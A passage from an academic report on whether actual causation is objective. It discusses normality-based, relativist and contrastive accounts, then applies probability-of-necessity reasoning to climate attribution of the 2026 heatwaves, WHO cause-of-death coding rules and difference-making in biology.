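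Since Y normally equals X, M₂ agrees with M₁ about every intervention on A, B and X. But A = 1 is no longer a cause, because B depends on A only when X and Y are both 0. Part (b) of the definition then requires B to remain 1, with A at 1, even when only one of X and Y returns to its actual value of 1. B is 0 when X and Y differ, so the test fails. M₃ adds another variable like X, which makes A = 1 a cause again, and M₄ adds a variable like Y to match it, so A = 1 again stops being a cause. The same method works on any model in which A and B are both 1 and independent of each other.

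No model in the sequence misrepresents the dependence. M₁ adds the information that B would depend on A if X were 0, and M₂ keeps it. Each larger model retains the earlier facts about dependence, even though the verdict on actual causation switches back and forth. This supports Halpern and Hitchcock's decision to look for objectivity in the dependence. However, general causal claims can also change with the choice of variables. Halpern cites Frederick Eberhardt's proof that adding variables can turn a cause into a non-cause under the definition of type causality given by James Woodward, a philosopher of science who defines causes by what happens under interventions.

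Halpern's use of normality stops these reversals under two conditions. First, a situation must not be at least as normal as what happened if a new variable takes a value in it other than the one its equation gives in the actual context. Second, the extension must preserve the old normality comparisons between what happened and the situations that interventions on the old variables would produce. Under these conditions, a single event that is not a cause can't become one. M₁ no longer reverses the verdict of M₀, because its witness sets X to 0 when X would have been 1. A cause can still become a non-cause, but it can't become a cause again after that.

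The result for joint causes is slightly weaker. A combination of events that is not a cause can become one, but only if some smaller part of it was a cause before. In Halpern's example, two optical scanners record a vote, and the record in one scanner is at first a cause of the candidate's victory by itself. The two records together are not a cause, because a cause can't have superfluous parts. Adding a variable stops the single record from being a cause, and the pair becomes one. Adding another variable then stops the pair from being a cause. Once a single event or a combination stops being a cause, it can't become one again.

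Halpern admits that the first condition is strong. Even in his own examples, the witness often differs from what the outside conditions would produce without being abnormal, as when neither Suzy nor Billy throws a rock. He thinks the condition is more reasonable for variables that nobody thought to mention, since these usually have their expected values. A child may first learn that throwing rocks breaks bottles, and later that the rock has to hit the bottle. After that, few further discoveries will matter except in very unusual circumstances.

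Normality makes verdicts more stable here, although critics usually blame it for making them depend on the observer. Two people with different ideas of what is normal could still reach different stable verdicts. The models already represented the same dependence relations, so normality was not needed to reconcile their equations.

### Which possibilities count?

In the road accident and in Halpern's sequence, the world determined the equations once the variables were chosen. But McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that even after we have chosen the variables and said what they stand for, whether an equation is true can depend on what we take to be possible.

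Alice is a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things. She lives in the yard of a factory that makes paint chips in two colors, scarlet and cyan. She sees a scarlet chip and pecks at it. Let X be 1 if the chip is red and 0 if it is not, and let Y be 1 if Alice pecks and 0 if she does not. The obvious equation is Y = X, which implies two counterfactuals:

- If the chip were not red, Alice would not peck.
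- If the chip were red, Alice would peck.

The first counterfactual is true. The second is true if we hold fixed how the factory works, because the only red chips it makes are scarlet. But if the chip could have been any physically possible color, it might have been crimson, and Alice would have ignored it. The second counterfactual is then false, and so is the equation. The pigeon, the chip and the meanings of the variables are the same in both cases, and only the range of possibilities, which McDonald calls a modal profile, is different.

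Someone might reply that this is like the stuck door, and that "red" is too coarse. If we use a variable for the exact shade, the equation is that Alice pecks if and only if the chip is scarlet, which is true on either range of possibilities. That seems right about Alice, but another of McDonald's examples is harder to handle this way. A single switch controls two lamps, and there is only one piece of copper wire to complete a circuit, so when one lamp is on, the other is off. If we hold the number of wires fixed, the lamps can't both be on, and we have to represent their being on as two values of a single variable. If there could have been a second piece of wire, both lamps could have been on, and they need separate variables.

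Suppose we cover both ranges in one model, with a variable for the number of wires and one for each lamp. The model then allows a single wire with both lamps on, which is impossible given how the lamps get their current. This is the same mistake as allowing Martha to say "hello" loudly without saying "hello". McDonald argues more generally that no model can coherently cover a universal range of possibilities, because some facts limit which others can hold.

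This causes trouble for any theory on which an event is an actual cause if it is one in at least one apt model. If every range of possibilities is allowed, some very odd things count as causes. In an example McDonald takes from Carolina Sartorio, the Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water her plant. He agrees but eats biscuits instead, and the plant dies. McDonald adds that the greenhouse is unlocked only from noon to 12:20, that the biscuits are out only during those twenty minutes, and that the tearoom is a twenty-minute run from the greenhouse. If we hold all this fixed, the Prince either eats biscuits or waters the plant, and the plant dies if and only if he eats biscuits. On such a theory, his eating biscuits therefore caused its death. That sounds wrong, because he could have done both if the tearoom were closer or the greenhouse were open longer.

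McDonald's answer is causal relativism, the view that something is a cause only relative to a range of possibilities. Given the locks and the biscuit schedule, the Prince's eating biscuits killed the plant, but given that he could have both eaten biscuits and watered the plant, it did not. Both claims are true, and the original claim sounded wrong only because it left out the range. Once we settle on a range, McDonald writes, "it is in no sense up to us what causes what." She expects that people usually prefer ranges that hold fixed only commonplace facts, because they can then rely on a causal claim without keeping track of locks and schedules.

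McDonald calls her view realist but not objective, because she denies that any one causal structure is uniquely correct. In this report's terms, her view makes causation relative but not mind-dependent.

In her treatment of the pen case, the equation is still Problem = min(Professor, Assistant), and the verdict depends on which alternatives to Monday's events are in the range.

| Alternatives in the range | Did the professor's act cause the problem? | Did the assistant's? |
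|---|---|---|
| Only the professor leaves his pen | Yes | No |
| Only the assistant leaves the pen | No | Yes |
| Either of them, or both, might leave the pens | Yes | Yes |

Norms lead people to the first row, where the assistant takes a pen in every situation and so makes no difference. McDonald suggests that if people can't judge the assistant without imagining the assistant acting differently, they start from a day when the professor obeys the policy and ask what the assistant's act would change. It would change nothing, because the receptionist has a pen that day whether or not the assistant takes one.

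So Ruth, who judges by the policy, is right relative to the first row, and Owen is right relative to the second. Their norms led them to notice different relations, but did not make those relations hold.

Halpern and Hitchcock could say something similar about their own theory, since Ruth doesn't decide whether the professor's act is a cause relative to her normality ordering. McDonald objects that people create norms such as the policy, but we can specify an ordering by listing situations, as we did for Ruth and Owen, without mentioning who prefers it. On both theories, causation is a relation with an extra place, and people consult norms to fill it.

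The remaining difference is what goes there. A range of possibilities can describe something about the world, as it does when the factory has no way to produce a crimson chip. A ranking that puts obedient professors above disobedient ones seems to describe only a standard, unless moral realists are right about such standards. But the range of possibilities has less of an advantage in the pen case, because nothing about the desk made it impossible for the assistant to leave the pen. The first row omits that possibility only because people aren't interested in it.

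### Caused it rather than what?

McDonald's view belongs to a family of theories on which a causal claim leaves something unsaid. Jonathan Schaffer thinks the missing parts are contrasts. He holds that causation relates four things rather than two, so a full causal claim has the form "C *rather than* C* causes E *rather than* E*", where C* and E* are alternatives to the events C and E. Roughly, the claim is true if E* would have happened had C* happened.

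Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism*, applies this to a train switch with three settings. "Broken" sends the train to disaster, "local" sends it slowly to the station and "express" sends it there quickly. Someone sets the switch to "local", and the passengers arrive. The setting caused them to arrive if the alternative is "broken", because they would otherwise have crashed, but not if the alternative is "express", because they would have arrived anyway. In the second case, it caused them to arrive slowly rather than quickly. The setting is the same in both cases, and each answer follows from facts about the tracks.

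In Schaffer's version of the road accident, an engineer says that poor road conditions caused it, and a detective replies that they didn't and that the drunk driver did. Philosophers have usually held that the detective's denial is false but appropriate, because road conditions aren't relevant to his inquiry. Schaffer objects that nobody has worked out this explanation in detail, and he argues that relevance can't explain the denial. He thinks both speakers can be right, because "caused" involves different contrasts for each of them. But he admits that there is no obvious general way to work out the contrasts from a conversation, and he concludes that the context-sensitivity of causal claims is still not well understood.

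Other accounts place the context sensitivity of causal claims elsewhere. Eric Swanson, in *Lessons from the Context Sensitivity of Causal Talk* (2010), suggests that speakers choose an event that is a good representative of a whole causal path to the effect. The conversation affects what counts as a good representative but not the path itself. *Necessary Connections in Context* revives the old idea that causes necessitate their effects, but restricts this to a limited set of possible worlds determined by two features of the context. The proposal is meant to explain why norms affect causal judgments and what people disagree about when they disagree about causes.

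Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, argue against Schaffer that whether one event caused another doesn't vary with the conversation. They suspect that his examples change the facts along with the conversation, and they hold that the answer stays the same once the facts are fully specified. If a railway switch was on "broken" and someone moved it to "local", moving it saved the passengers, even if everybody is talking about "express". If "broken" was never a realistic setting, moving the switch to "local" made no difference to whether they arrived.

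In their best example, an assassin considers putting 10 milligrams of poison in a victim's coffee but puts in 5. Either dose would have killed him. Suppose the larger dose is the only alternative anyone has in mind, and people are regretting that the victim is no longer alive. On Schaffer's theory, it should then be true to say that putting 5 milligrams in the coffee was not a cause of his death, since putting in 5 milligrams rather than 10 did not cause him to die rather than live. Nobody would be tempted to say this. The possibility of no poison seems to matter whether or not anyone mentions it.

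Montminy and Russo define one event as a cause of another if some relevant alternative to the first would have led to a significantly different outcome, leaving aside preemption and similar complications. They always count the complete absence of the event as a relevant alternative. On their definition, the professor's act and the assistant's act are therefore both causes of the receptionist's problem, and oxygen is a cause of every forest fire, regardless of who is speaking.

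Montminy and Russo appeal to norms to handle omissions. They think a gardener's failure to water some flowers caused them to wilt but the Queen's failure did not, because the gardener has a contract to water them and no standard of any kind requires the Queen to. On their view, an alternative is relevant if any norm supports it, whether statistical, functional, moral, social or prudential, so speakers don't have to choose between conflicting norms. But they accept that this makes relevance depend partly on human interests.

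Their relation is therefore partly mind-dependent, even though it is the same in every conversation. McDonald's relation varies with the range of possibilities but holds regardless of what people think. So showing that causation isn't relative does not show that it is independent of minds.

McDonnell (2015), in *Counterfactuals and Counterparts*, thinks that contrastive theories and theories based on models have undermined the ordinary belief that causation is a natural relation, like one event's coming before another. He wants a causal relation that doesn't vary with context, so he proposes one account of when events are causally connected and another of when causal statements are true, which can vary. Both accounts use counterfactual dependence. Menzies had objected that it would be surprising if people used the same idea of making a difference in two separate ways, and McDonnell accepts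 that he has to explain how the two accounts fit together.

The poison example is good evidence against the view that conversational context can set any contrast at all. It is weaker evidence against McDonald, who can say that ordinary claims about poisoning almost always include the possibility of no poison. The dispute matters little to whether dependence is objective, because Schaffer, McDonald, and Montminy and Russo can all agree about what would have happened to the victim with 10 milligrams, with 5 and with none.

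### Would there be causes without agents?

All of these theories assume that there are facts about what would happen if someone changed one thing and left the rest alone. In *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), Peter Menzies and Huw Price questioned whether even these facts are independent of us. They proposed that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. They compared causation to color. On a common view, to be red is to look red to normal observers in normal conditions, so we can't fully explain redness without mentioning observers. They thought that explaining causation fully likewise requires mentioning agents.

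One objection is that "bringing about" already means causing. Menzies and Price answered that people know what it is to bring something about from their own experience of acting, before they have any general concept of a cause, just as they know what red looks like before they have a theory of color. Another is that some causes are events that no agent can bring about, such as the movement of continental plates that causes an earthquake. They replied that such events resemble others that people can control, such as the events in a seismologist's model.

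Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that this reply fails. A small model in a laboratory is a guide to earthquakes only if the same causal processes are at work in both. So we have to understand what it is for plates to cause an earthquake before we can tell whether the model resembles a real earthquake in the right way.

Woodward keeps the connection between causation and manipulation but doesn't require an agent. For him, an intervention on X with respect to Y is a process that changes X, affects Y only through X, and isn't correlated with other causes of Y. A gust of wind can be an intervention, and so can a human action. Like Halpern and Pearl, Woodward isn't trying to reduce causation to something non-causal. He thinks the wish to control things explains why people are interested in causes and how they came to think about them. It doesn't follow that causes exist only because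 of that wish, just as people's need to eat explains why they study which plants are poisonous but not why those plants are poisonous.

Context also plays a small role in Woodward's theory of explanation. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), he uses it only to fix the contrast in a "why" question, and the quality of an explanation does not otherwise depend on the conversation. The paper presents this as a limitation, on the grounds that a theory of explanation should say more about what speakers and listeners need. But a theory of good explanation can include those needs without making the underlying dependence vary with them.

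Price developed a different challenge in *Causal Perspectivalism* (2007), which Woodward's gust of wind doesn't answer. It concerns the direction of causation, which we assume when we write an equation that goes from air pressure to a barometer's reading and not the other way. Price argues that the difference between cause and effect reflects the situation of someone deciding what to do, who treats the past as fixed and the future as open. He imagines creatures who remember what we call the future and deliberate about what we call the past. They would take many of our effects for causes. Since the basic laws of physics barely distinguish the two directions of time, Price doubts that either they or we would be mistaken.

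One reply is that patterns in the world give causation a direction independently of agents. Suppose someone records the air pressure around a barometer and the barometer's reading for years. The two match even on days when someone puts the barometer in a chamber and pumps out the air, but not on days when someone holds the needle in place. This difference is in the record however one interprets it.

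Price's defenders can answer that this treats the hand and the pump as outside influences. We assume that they were unrelated to the pressure and the reading beforehand, while a creature with the opposite orientation in time would look for things that were unrelated afterwards. This is a serious answer, but if influences usually start out unrelated and become correlated later, that is a physical difference between past and future. Price also traces our orientation in time to a physical fact, the steady increase in entropy in our part of the universe, so even on his view the agent's standpoint is not arbitrary.

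Price's conclusion would also make dependence relative to observers, but in a very different way from what worried critics of norms. Ruth and Owen disagree about fairness, but they both remember the past and plan for the future, as do the engineer, the educator, the sociologist and the psychologist. If Price is right, the equations hold relative to a standpoint that all people share, so no dispute between people about causes arises from a difference in that standpoint.

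The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn first defines causation relative to an observer and then tries to make the definition objective. His observer has a ranking function, which assigns each proposition a number for how firmly she disbelieves it, with 0 for propositions she doesn't disbelieve. One proposition is a reason for another if learning the first would make her believe the second more firmly. A direct cause is an earlier event that is a reason for a later one, given everything else that had happened by then. For example, a falling barometer is a reason to expect a storm, but once the observer takes the air pressure into account, she learns nothing more about the weather from the reading, so it isn't a cause of the storm.

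As it stands, this makes causes depend on what the observer believes, so two observers could disagree without either being wrong. In *Causal Laws Are Objectifications of Inductive Schemes* (1993), Spohn asks which features of such a state of belief can correspond to something true or false about the world. He finds that causal relations can, but only under restrictions he calls substantial, though reasonable, while the relation of being a reason for something can't, because it depends too much on what else the observer believes.

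Spohn's results can't show that causation began as a feature of belief, and someone who already accepts objective dependence doesn't need to reach it through belief. The results are more useful to someone who suspects, as Hume did, that the connection between cause and effect comes from the mind. Even that person can separate a part of the connection that the world makes true or false from a part that it doesn't, though they still have to start from a set of variables. Halpern and Hitchcock note that Spohn has also studied how a model with fewer variables should relate to one with more, although his theory of causation is quite different from theirs.

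## Are scientific causal claims still objective?

Suppose researchers randomly give 1,000 patients a drug and another 1,000 a placebo. A year later, 100 patients in the first group and 150 in the second have died. The researchers conclude that the drug cuts the risk of death from 15 percent to 10 percent. This is a claim about what happens under an intervention, so Ruth and Owen could both accept it, whatever they thought was normal or fair. Policy predictions have the same form. An economist who says that a carbon tax would reduce emissions by a tenth is comparing what would happen with and without the tax. Most laboratory results are also claims of this kind. Because Halpern and Hitchcock separate dependence from norms, all these claims remain objective to the extent that dependence is.

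The trial doesn't show whether the drug saved any particular patient. If the drug never kills anyone, about 850 of the 900 survivors who took it would have lived anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. "The drug saved Mrs. Patel" is a claim about a single past event. The same is true of the claims that emissions caused a heatwave, an asteroid caused the dinosaurs' extinction, a fall caused a death and a drunk driver caused an accident. These look like claims of actual causation, and Halpern and Hitchcock say actual causation depends partly on norms.

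### How likely is it that emissions were necessary?

Scientists who study extreme weather often make claims about single events. According to the National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather and Climate Events and Their Impacts* (2026), their field seeks to assess how much climate change contributed to a specific event. The usual method is to estimate the probability of such an event in the actual climate (p₁) and in a climate without human emissions (p₀). Since nobody can observe the second climate, researchers simulate both.

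Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, connected this method to Pearl's causal models. They define the probability of necessity, PN, as the probability that the event would not have happened without the cause, given that both in fact happened. It is therefore the probability that the cause passes the but-for test in this particular case. Under two assumptions,

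PN = 1 − p₀/p₁.

Suppose the chance of a heatwave in a given summer is 0.04 in the actual climate and 0.01 without emissions. Then PN = 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75. To see why, imagine 100 summers that differ in natural conditions, such as winds and ocean temperatures. Four have a heatwave with emissions, and one does without them. If emissions never prevent a heatwave, that one is among the four, and the other three would not have had a heatwave without emissions. Our summer was one of the four, but we don't know which, so the probability that emissions were necessary for its heatwave is 0.75.

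The formula assumes that emissions never prevent a heatwave. Without this assumption, the single heatwave in the cooler climate might have come in a fifth summer, in which case all four heatwaves in the warmer climate needed the emissions. The formula then gives only a lower bound. It also assumes that nothing else affects both the emissions and the heatwave, which is true in the simulations because researchers set the emissions themselves.

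A PN of 0.75 means there is a 75% probability that the emissions were needed for the heatwave, not that they were three quarters of the cause. In all four summers the heatwave also needed the right winds, so the winds could have a PN close to 1, and the two figures would add up to more than 1. Kaiserman (2016) argues in *Cause and Context* that one cause can contribute more than another to the same effect, although causation does not come in degrees. PN does not measure this kind of contribution.

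The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that this kind of analysis can't confirm that climate change caused a particular event. Similarly, it argues, if a die is loaded to double the chance of a six, rolling a six doesn't prove that the loading caused it. This is right, but we can still put a lower bound on the probability that the six wouldn't have come up without the loading. That probability is at least 1 − (1/6)/(2/6) = 0.5, and it would be at least 0.8 if the loading made a six five times as likely. Hannart and colleagues think that scientists who say emissions changed only the probability of an event are often too cautious, and sometimes wrong.

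They trace part of this caution to a confusion between necessary and sufficient causes. The climate scientist Kevin Trenberth argued that nobody can say emissions caused a single event, because every event has many causes. Hannart and colleagues answer that this would follow only if a cause had to be sufficient as well as necessary. They imagine someone who fires a gun in a seemingly deserted place and hits a stranger a kilometer away. The shot was almost certainly necessary for the injury, although such a shot would hardly ever injure anyone. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the chance that adding the cause would have produced the event, given that neither in fact occurred. Under the same assumptions, PS equals 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀), which is only 0.03 for the heatwave above.

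### What researchers choose and what they find

If we compare with a climate in which the heatwave had a 0.02 chance instead of 0.01, PN falls from 0.75 to 0.5. That climate might be the one in 1990, when people had already caused some warming. The heatwave is the same, but the question is now whether the emissions since 1990 were necessary for it. The choice of baseline could matter in a civil case, where Hannart and colleagues put the threshold for PN at one half. A plaintiff could win comfortably with the first baseline but be at the borderline with the second.

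Researchers also have to define the event. Hannart and colleagues say that the choice of a measure and a threshold is largely arbitrary. They take the European heatwave of 2003 to be a summer at least 1.6°C warmer than average, and assume that such a summer comes once in 125 years with emissions and once in 1,250 years without them. PN is then 0.9 and PS is 0.0072. If the event is instead at least one such summer in 200 years, its chances are about 0.80 and 0.15, so PN is about 0.81 and PS about 0.76. Emissions now look close to sufficient as well as necessary, because the event no longer has to happen in one particular year. (The calculation unrealistically treats the climate as constant for 200 years. Hannart and colleagues expect a more realistic one to lower PS.)

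The probabilities are hard to estimate, but they are not a matter of choice. In the study behind the 2003 example, estimates of the time between such summers without emissions ranged from 350 to 2,500 years. If we keep the figure of 125 years for the actual climate, PN could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.95. Better models and longer records could narrow that range.

All of these choices appear in World Weather Attribution's *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026), a study of the heatwave that broke records across Europe in June 2026. It defines the event as the three hottest days and nights over the worst-affected area, and compares the present climate with those of 1976 and 2003. In 2003, days this hot would have been about ten times less likely, and nights this hot more than a hundred times less likely. In 1976, temperatures like these would have been virtually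 impossible in June and highly unlikely at any time of year.

If the assumptions behind the formula hold, we can convert these ratios into probabilities of necessity. The table also includes the Australian heatwave of January 2026, which climate change made five times more likely, according to Down To Earth's *Australia's January heatwave was 'five times more likely' due to climate change* (2026).

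| Event and comparison | How many times likelier | PN |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration, chances of 0.04 and 0.02 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Illustration, chances of 0.04 and 0.01 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Australia, January 2026 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Europe, June 2026, days, compared with 2003 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Europe, June 2026, nights, compared with 2003 | more than 100 | more than 0.99 |

The last two rows describe the same heatwave but don't conflict, because one is about the days and the other about the nights. Both concern only the change in climate since 2003, not all human influence.

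News reports don't always keep the comparison clear. St. John (2026), in *Europe is warming twice as fast as the rest of the planet*, first reported that the heat would not have been possible without climate change, and then that it would have been virtually impossible five decades ago. These claims differ because the climate of 1976 was not the climate there would have been without people. By then, people had been changing the climate for over a century with greenhouse gases, which warm it, and sulfate pollution, which cools it.

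The effect can also be how hot it was, rather than whether there was a heatwave. World Weather Attribution estimated that a similar heatwave would have been about 3.5°C cooler by day in June 1976 and 2°C cooler in June 2003. Claims like these don't depend on a threshold. B360's *Climate change to blame for intensity of Europe heatwave* (2026) reported that the scientists called climate change "unequivocally" responsible for the *intensity* of the heat, and they may have had this kind of claim in mind.

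### Holding the weather fixed

High pressure that stalled over Europe and hot air from North Africa produced the June heat. Researchers disagree about how to treat such weather patterns. As *A Common Framework for Approaches to Extreme Event Attribution* explains, researchers using the risk-based approach ask how the likelihood of a whole class of similar events has changed, and treat natural variability as noise. Those using the storyline approach take some features of the event as given, such as the weather pattern, and ask what climate change added.

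Zanchi, Holmberg and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic climate change amplified the June 2026 Western European heatwave*, used a method close to the second approach. They searched the records for days with a similar air-pressure pattern and found that those days were up to 2.5°C warmer in 1988–2025 than in 1950–1987. They attribute the heat to both human-driven warming and natural variability, which helped produce the high pressure.

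The Halpern-Pearl definition uses the same device when it holds some variables at their actual values and changes the candidate cause. In both cases, the choice of what to hold fixed matters. Zanchi and colleagues also found that such patterns now last longer. If warming is part of the reason, a comparison that holds the pattern fixed leaves out some of warming's effect.

Bobadilla (2024) notes in *Synergies Between the Storyline Approach and the Philosophy of Scientific Understanding* that the two approaches can lead to conflicting conclusions. This can happen if, for example, emissions make a certain kind of storm rarer but wetter, and only these storms flood a town. The table gives invented counts of storms and floods in 1,000 sets of natural conditions.

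| | Without emissions | With emissions |
|---|---|---|
| The storm forms | 100 | 40 |
| The storm floods the town | 20 | 20 |

A risk-based study would find no effect, because the chance of a flood is the same in both columns. But suppose that all 40 storms that form with emissions would also have formed without them, and that a fifth would still have flooded the town. That makes 8 floods, compared with 20 in the warmer climate. If the extra rain never stops a storm from flooding the town, the other 12 floods needed the emissions, so the probability that a given flood needed them is 12/20, or 0.6. The total stayed the same because the emissions also prevented 12 floods by stopping other storms from forming.

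Both results are correct. An insurer setting next year's premiums needs to know that floods are no more common. A homeowner asking whether her house would have stayed dry without the emissions needs the 0.6 probability. The usual formula gives 1 − 20/20 = 0 for her flood, but that is only a lower bound, because in this example emissions sometimes prevent floods.

Lloyd and Oreskes report in *Climate Change Attribution* that most specialists reacted very negatively to the storyline approach, and that some thought it weakened scientific standards. They argue that neither this approach nor its rival is right or wrong in itself, because societies may care more about overestimating harm in some contexts and underestimating it in others. They seem right about the choice of method. But if two scientists hold the same things fixed, compare the same climates and get different numbers, at least one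 of them is mistaken.

### Values in the question and values in the answer

Winsberg, Oreskes and Lloyd (2019), in *Severe Weather Event Attribution*, emphasize that social values play a role in both approaches. Whether this threatens objectivity depends on what that role is.

Researchers' values can determine which questions they study. Someone who cares about the elderly may study hot nights, which give the body no chance to recover, while a railroad engineer may study hot afternoons, when tracks buckle. Each can still accept the other's results.

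Values can also affect how much evidence a scientist wants before she makes a claim. If a false alarm would be harmful, she may refuse to say that emissions caused a heatwave until PN is above 0.95. A health ministry deciding whether to open cooling centers might act on 0.6. The scientist and the ministry can report the same estimate of PN even though they disagree about what to do with it.

Similar decisions arise within a study, and these are harder to separate from the result. To estimate the chance of heat that has hardly ever occurred, researchers must assume a shape for the extreme end of the temperature distribution. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) compares three ways of modeling extremes to see how much such assumptions affect the conclusions. If a scientist chose a model because it produced an alarming number, her values would affect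 her answer. But that answer could be wrong, and other researchers could show this by testing the model against new records.

The situation is different if values help determine which answer is true. Suppose, as a simplification, that the June heatwave needed both human emissions, E, and the high-pressure system, P. Then H = min(E, P), which has the same form as the equation for the pens. A campaigner thinks the emissions were wrong, so on Halpern and Hitchcock's definition she should count them as a cause. An oil executive thinks that burning fuel is normal and that a world without it would be very strange, so on the same definition he should not count them as a cause. Like Ruth and Owen, they could agree about all the facts, including every temperature reading and simulation.

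This is the clearest threat that normative theories pose to science. It doesn't affect the estimates in the heatwave studies, because PN is the probability that a but-for claim is true. If the campaigner and the executive accept the data and the assumptions, both should accept a PN of 0.9 for the hot days relative to 2003. The threat does arise if someone infers from that number that emissions, and not the weather, were *the* cause.

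### One cause for every death

Death statistics single out one cause. An international conference agreed in 1948 that the main tables should count each death under its underlying cause, according to *Cause of death*, a guide from the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022) defines the underlying cause as the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to death". For deaths from injury, it can also be the circumstances of the accident or violence that produced the injury.

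In one of WHO's examples, a patient trips on a carpet, breaks a hip, gets pneumonia and dies. The doctor lists these events on the death certificate from last to first. The pneumonia is the terminal cause, meaning the one that led directly to death, and the trip is the starting point. Presumably the patient would have lived if any one of the three had not happened, so the but-for test doesn't distinguish the trip from the pneumonia. WHO's definition is meant to help prevent deaths. Health workers do this by breaking the chain of events, and safer floors might prevent a death that starts with a trip on a carpet. This is close to Hitchcock and Knobe's view that causal judgments direct people to good targets for intervention, although in WHO's case a committee has written down the criteria.

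The same purpose leads WHO to reject some causal links that doctors would accept. Coders can't attribute a suicide to anything else, even if the certificate gives depression as its cause. With a few exceptions, they can't attribute an accident to a disease either. For example, they can attribute a fall to a weak bone, but not to an epileptic seizure. WHO acknowledges that some of its instructions may look wrong from a purely medical point of view, and asks countries not to correct them on their own, because the figures would no longer be comparable.

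The underlying cause is not always the first link, either. In another example, hardening of the arteries throughout the body leads to hardening of the heart's arteries and then to a heart attack. The general condition started the sequence, but special instructions move the underlying cause forward twice, so the death counts as a heart attack. The American coding manual, CDC's *Instructions for Classification of Underlying and Multiple Causes of Death* (2021), likewise allows a more suitable cause to replace the originating one.

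The order in which a death certificate lists conditions can change the cause that coders select. Two of WHO's sample certificates list pneumonia on the first line. On the second line, one has "hip fracture and heart failure", and the other has the same conditions in reverse. On the third line, the first certificate lists a trip on a carpet before coronary atherosclerosis, and the second lists them the other way round. On each line, coders look for the first condition that could have caused the one they have already chosen, so they trace the first death to the trip and the second to heart disease.

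The order in which a doctor writes two conditions makes no difference to what killed the patient, but WHO needs some way to break ties if each death is to appear once in the tables, and any fixed rule will do. The result is mind-dependent, because people made the rules, but it isn't up to the individual coder. WHO offers software that applies the rules automatically. A claim such as "under the ICD-11 rules, the underlying cause was a fall" can be true or false, and anyone can check it.

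Readers may mistake a change in how deaths are classified for a change in how people die. If WHO decided to accept suicide as due to depression, recorded deaths from depression would rise and recorded suicides would fall, even if the deaths themselves were the same. WHO recommends recording all the conditions on the certificate as well as the underlying cause, which lets researchers study links that the main tables leave out.

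### Genes, enzymes and actual differences

Scientists also select causes when they make general claims, especially in biology. To make RNA, a cell needs DNA, a supply of chemical building blocks and an enzyme, RNA polymerase, which builds the RNA using the DNA as a template. Yet biologists single out the DNA as what determines the RNA's sequence. Some critics object that all these factors are equally necessary and that emphasizing genes is a prejudice. If biologists have an objective reason for singling out DNA, perhaps other scientists can select causes without norms too.

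The philosopher C. Kenneth Waters proposed such a reason in *Causes That Make a Difference* (2007). He distinguishes factors that *would* make a difference if they varied from those that *actually* make one. Roughly, X is an actual difference maker for Y in a population if Y varies there, changing X would change Y, and the actual variation in X accounts for at least some of the variation in Y. If fruit flies in a laboratory have the same food and temperature but different eye colors, a difference in their genes may account for the difference in color. The food is just as necessary for having eyes, but it doesn't explain why some eyes are red and others purple.

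This also distinguishes the match from the oxygen. Oxygen is present in most places all the time, but lit matches are not, so matches account for more of the variation in where fires start. Drawing this distinction doesn't require disapproving of arson. Like frequencies, though, this approach can't distinguish the professor from the assistant.

However, the answer can change with the population. Phenylketonuria is an inherited condition in which the body can't properly break down phenylalanine, a substance found in most protein. Untreated, it leads to severe intellectual disability, but a special diet from birth largely prevents this. The disability requires both the mutation and an ordinary diet, so it has the same equation as a fire that needs a match and oxygen. The mutation is the actual difference maker among children who all eat ordinary food, while the diet is the actual difference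 maker among children who all have the mutation. Both are facts about the children, but they don't determine which group a researcher should study.

James Woodward suggested further criteria in *Causation in Biology* (2010). A causal relation is *stable* if it continues to hold when background conditions change. It is *specific*, in one of his senses, if many different values of the cause lead to many different values of the effect. A radio's tuning dial has specific control over what one hears, but its on/off switch doesn't. DNA is more like the dial, because a stretch of 100 bases could have any of 4¹⁰⁰ sequences (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰), and each would give a different RNA. The polymerase is more like the switch, because its presence or absence only determines whether there is any RNA.

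In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's "Variables Problem"* (2016), L. R. Franklin-Hall argues that Woodward, who prefers explanations at the right level of detail, puts too few limits on which variables an explanation may use. Depending on the variables, his standards either fail to favor the more abstract explanations or favor ones so abstract that they are almost empty. Specificity seems open to a similar objection. The polymerase is a switch if its only values are "present" and "absent", but it becomes a dial as well if we include every possible mutant of the enzyme, some of which would miscopy the DNA in their own ways.

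A defender can fairly reply that cells don't actually contain all those mutants, but this reply combines specificity with Waters's requirement of actual variation, and so brings back the choice of population. It also doesn't always favor genes alone, because animal and plant cells often cut up an RNA and join the pieces in different ways, and Waters accepts that the molecules responsible also make specific differences.

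In another paper, Franklin-Hall proposes that a good explanation balances abstraction against stability, leaving out as much as it can while the remaining factors still reliably produce the effect. All three philosophers therefore think scientists can select causes by objective features rather than by interest alone. Their criteria can favor different factors, and a scientist's purpose may decide which criterion she uses. But once she asks for the most specific cause among the factors that vary in a certain population, the answer doesn't depend on what she approves of.

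### Three ways to state a single-event claim

Scientists can keep norms out of claims about single events by restating those claims as claims about dependence that name the alternative, as contrastive theories recommend. Instead of "climate change caused the heatwave", a scientist can say that the warming since 2003 made the hottest days about 2°C hotter than they would otherwise have been. The campaigner and the executive can both accept this claim, and it is more informative than the original.

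But such restatements lose some cases of preemption and overdetermination. Suppose volcanic eruptions would have wiped out the dinosaurs a little later if the asteroid had missed. Then whether they went extinct or survived to the present did not depend on the asteroid. Paleontologists could still correctly say that the asteroid made them die out earlier, and that may be enough. Timing doesn't help if two factories poison a river on the same day, each with enough waste to kill all the fish at once, because neither the deaths nor their timing depends on either factory alone. The fish would have lived if *both* factories had kept their waste out of the river, but a court with only one of the owners before it would still need to decide whether that owner's factory caused the deaths.

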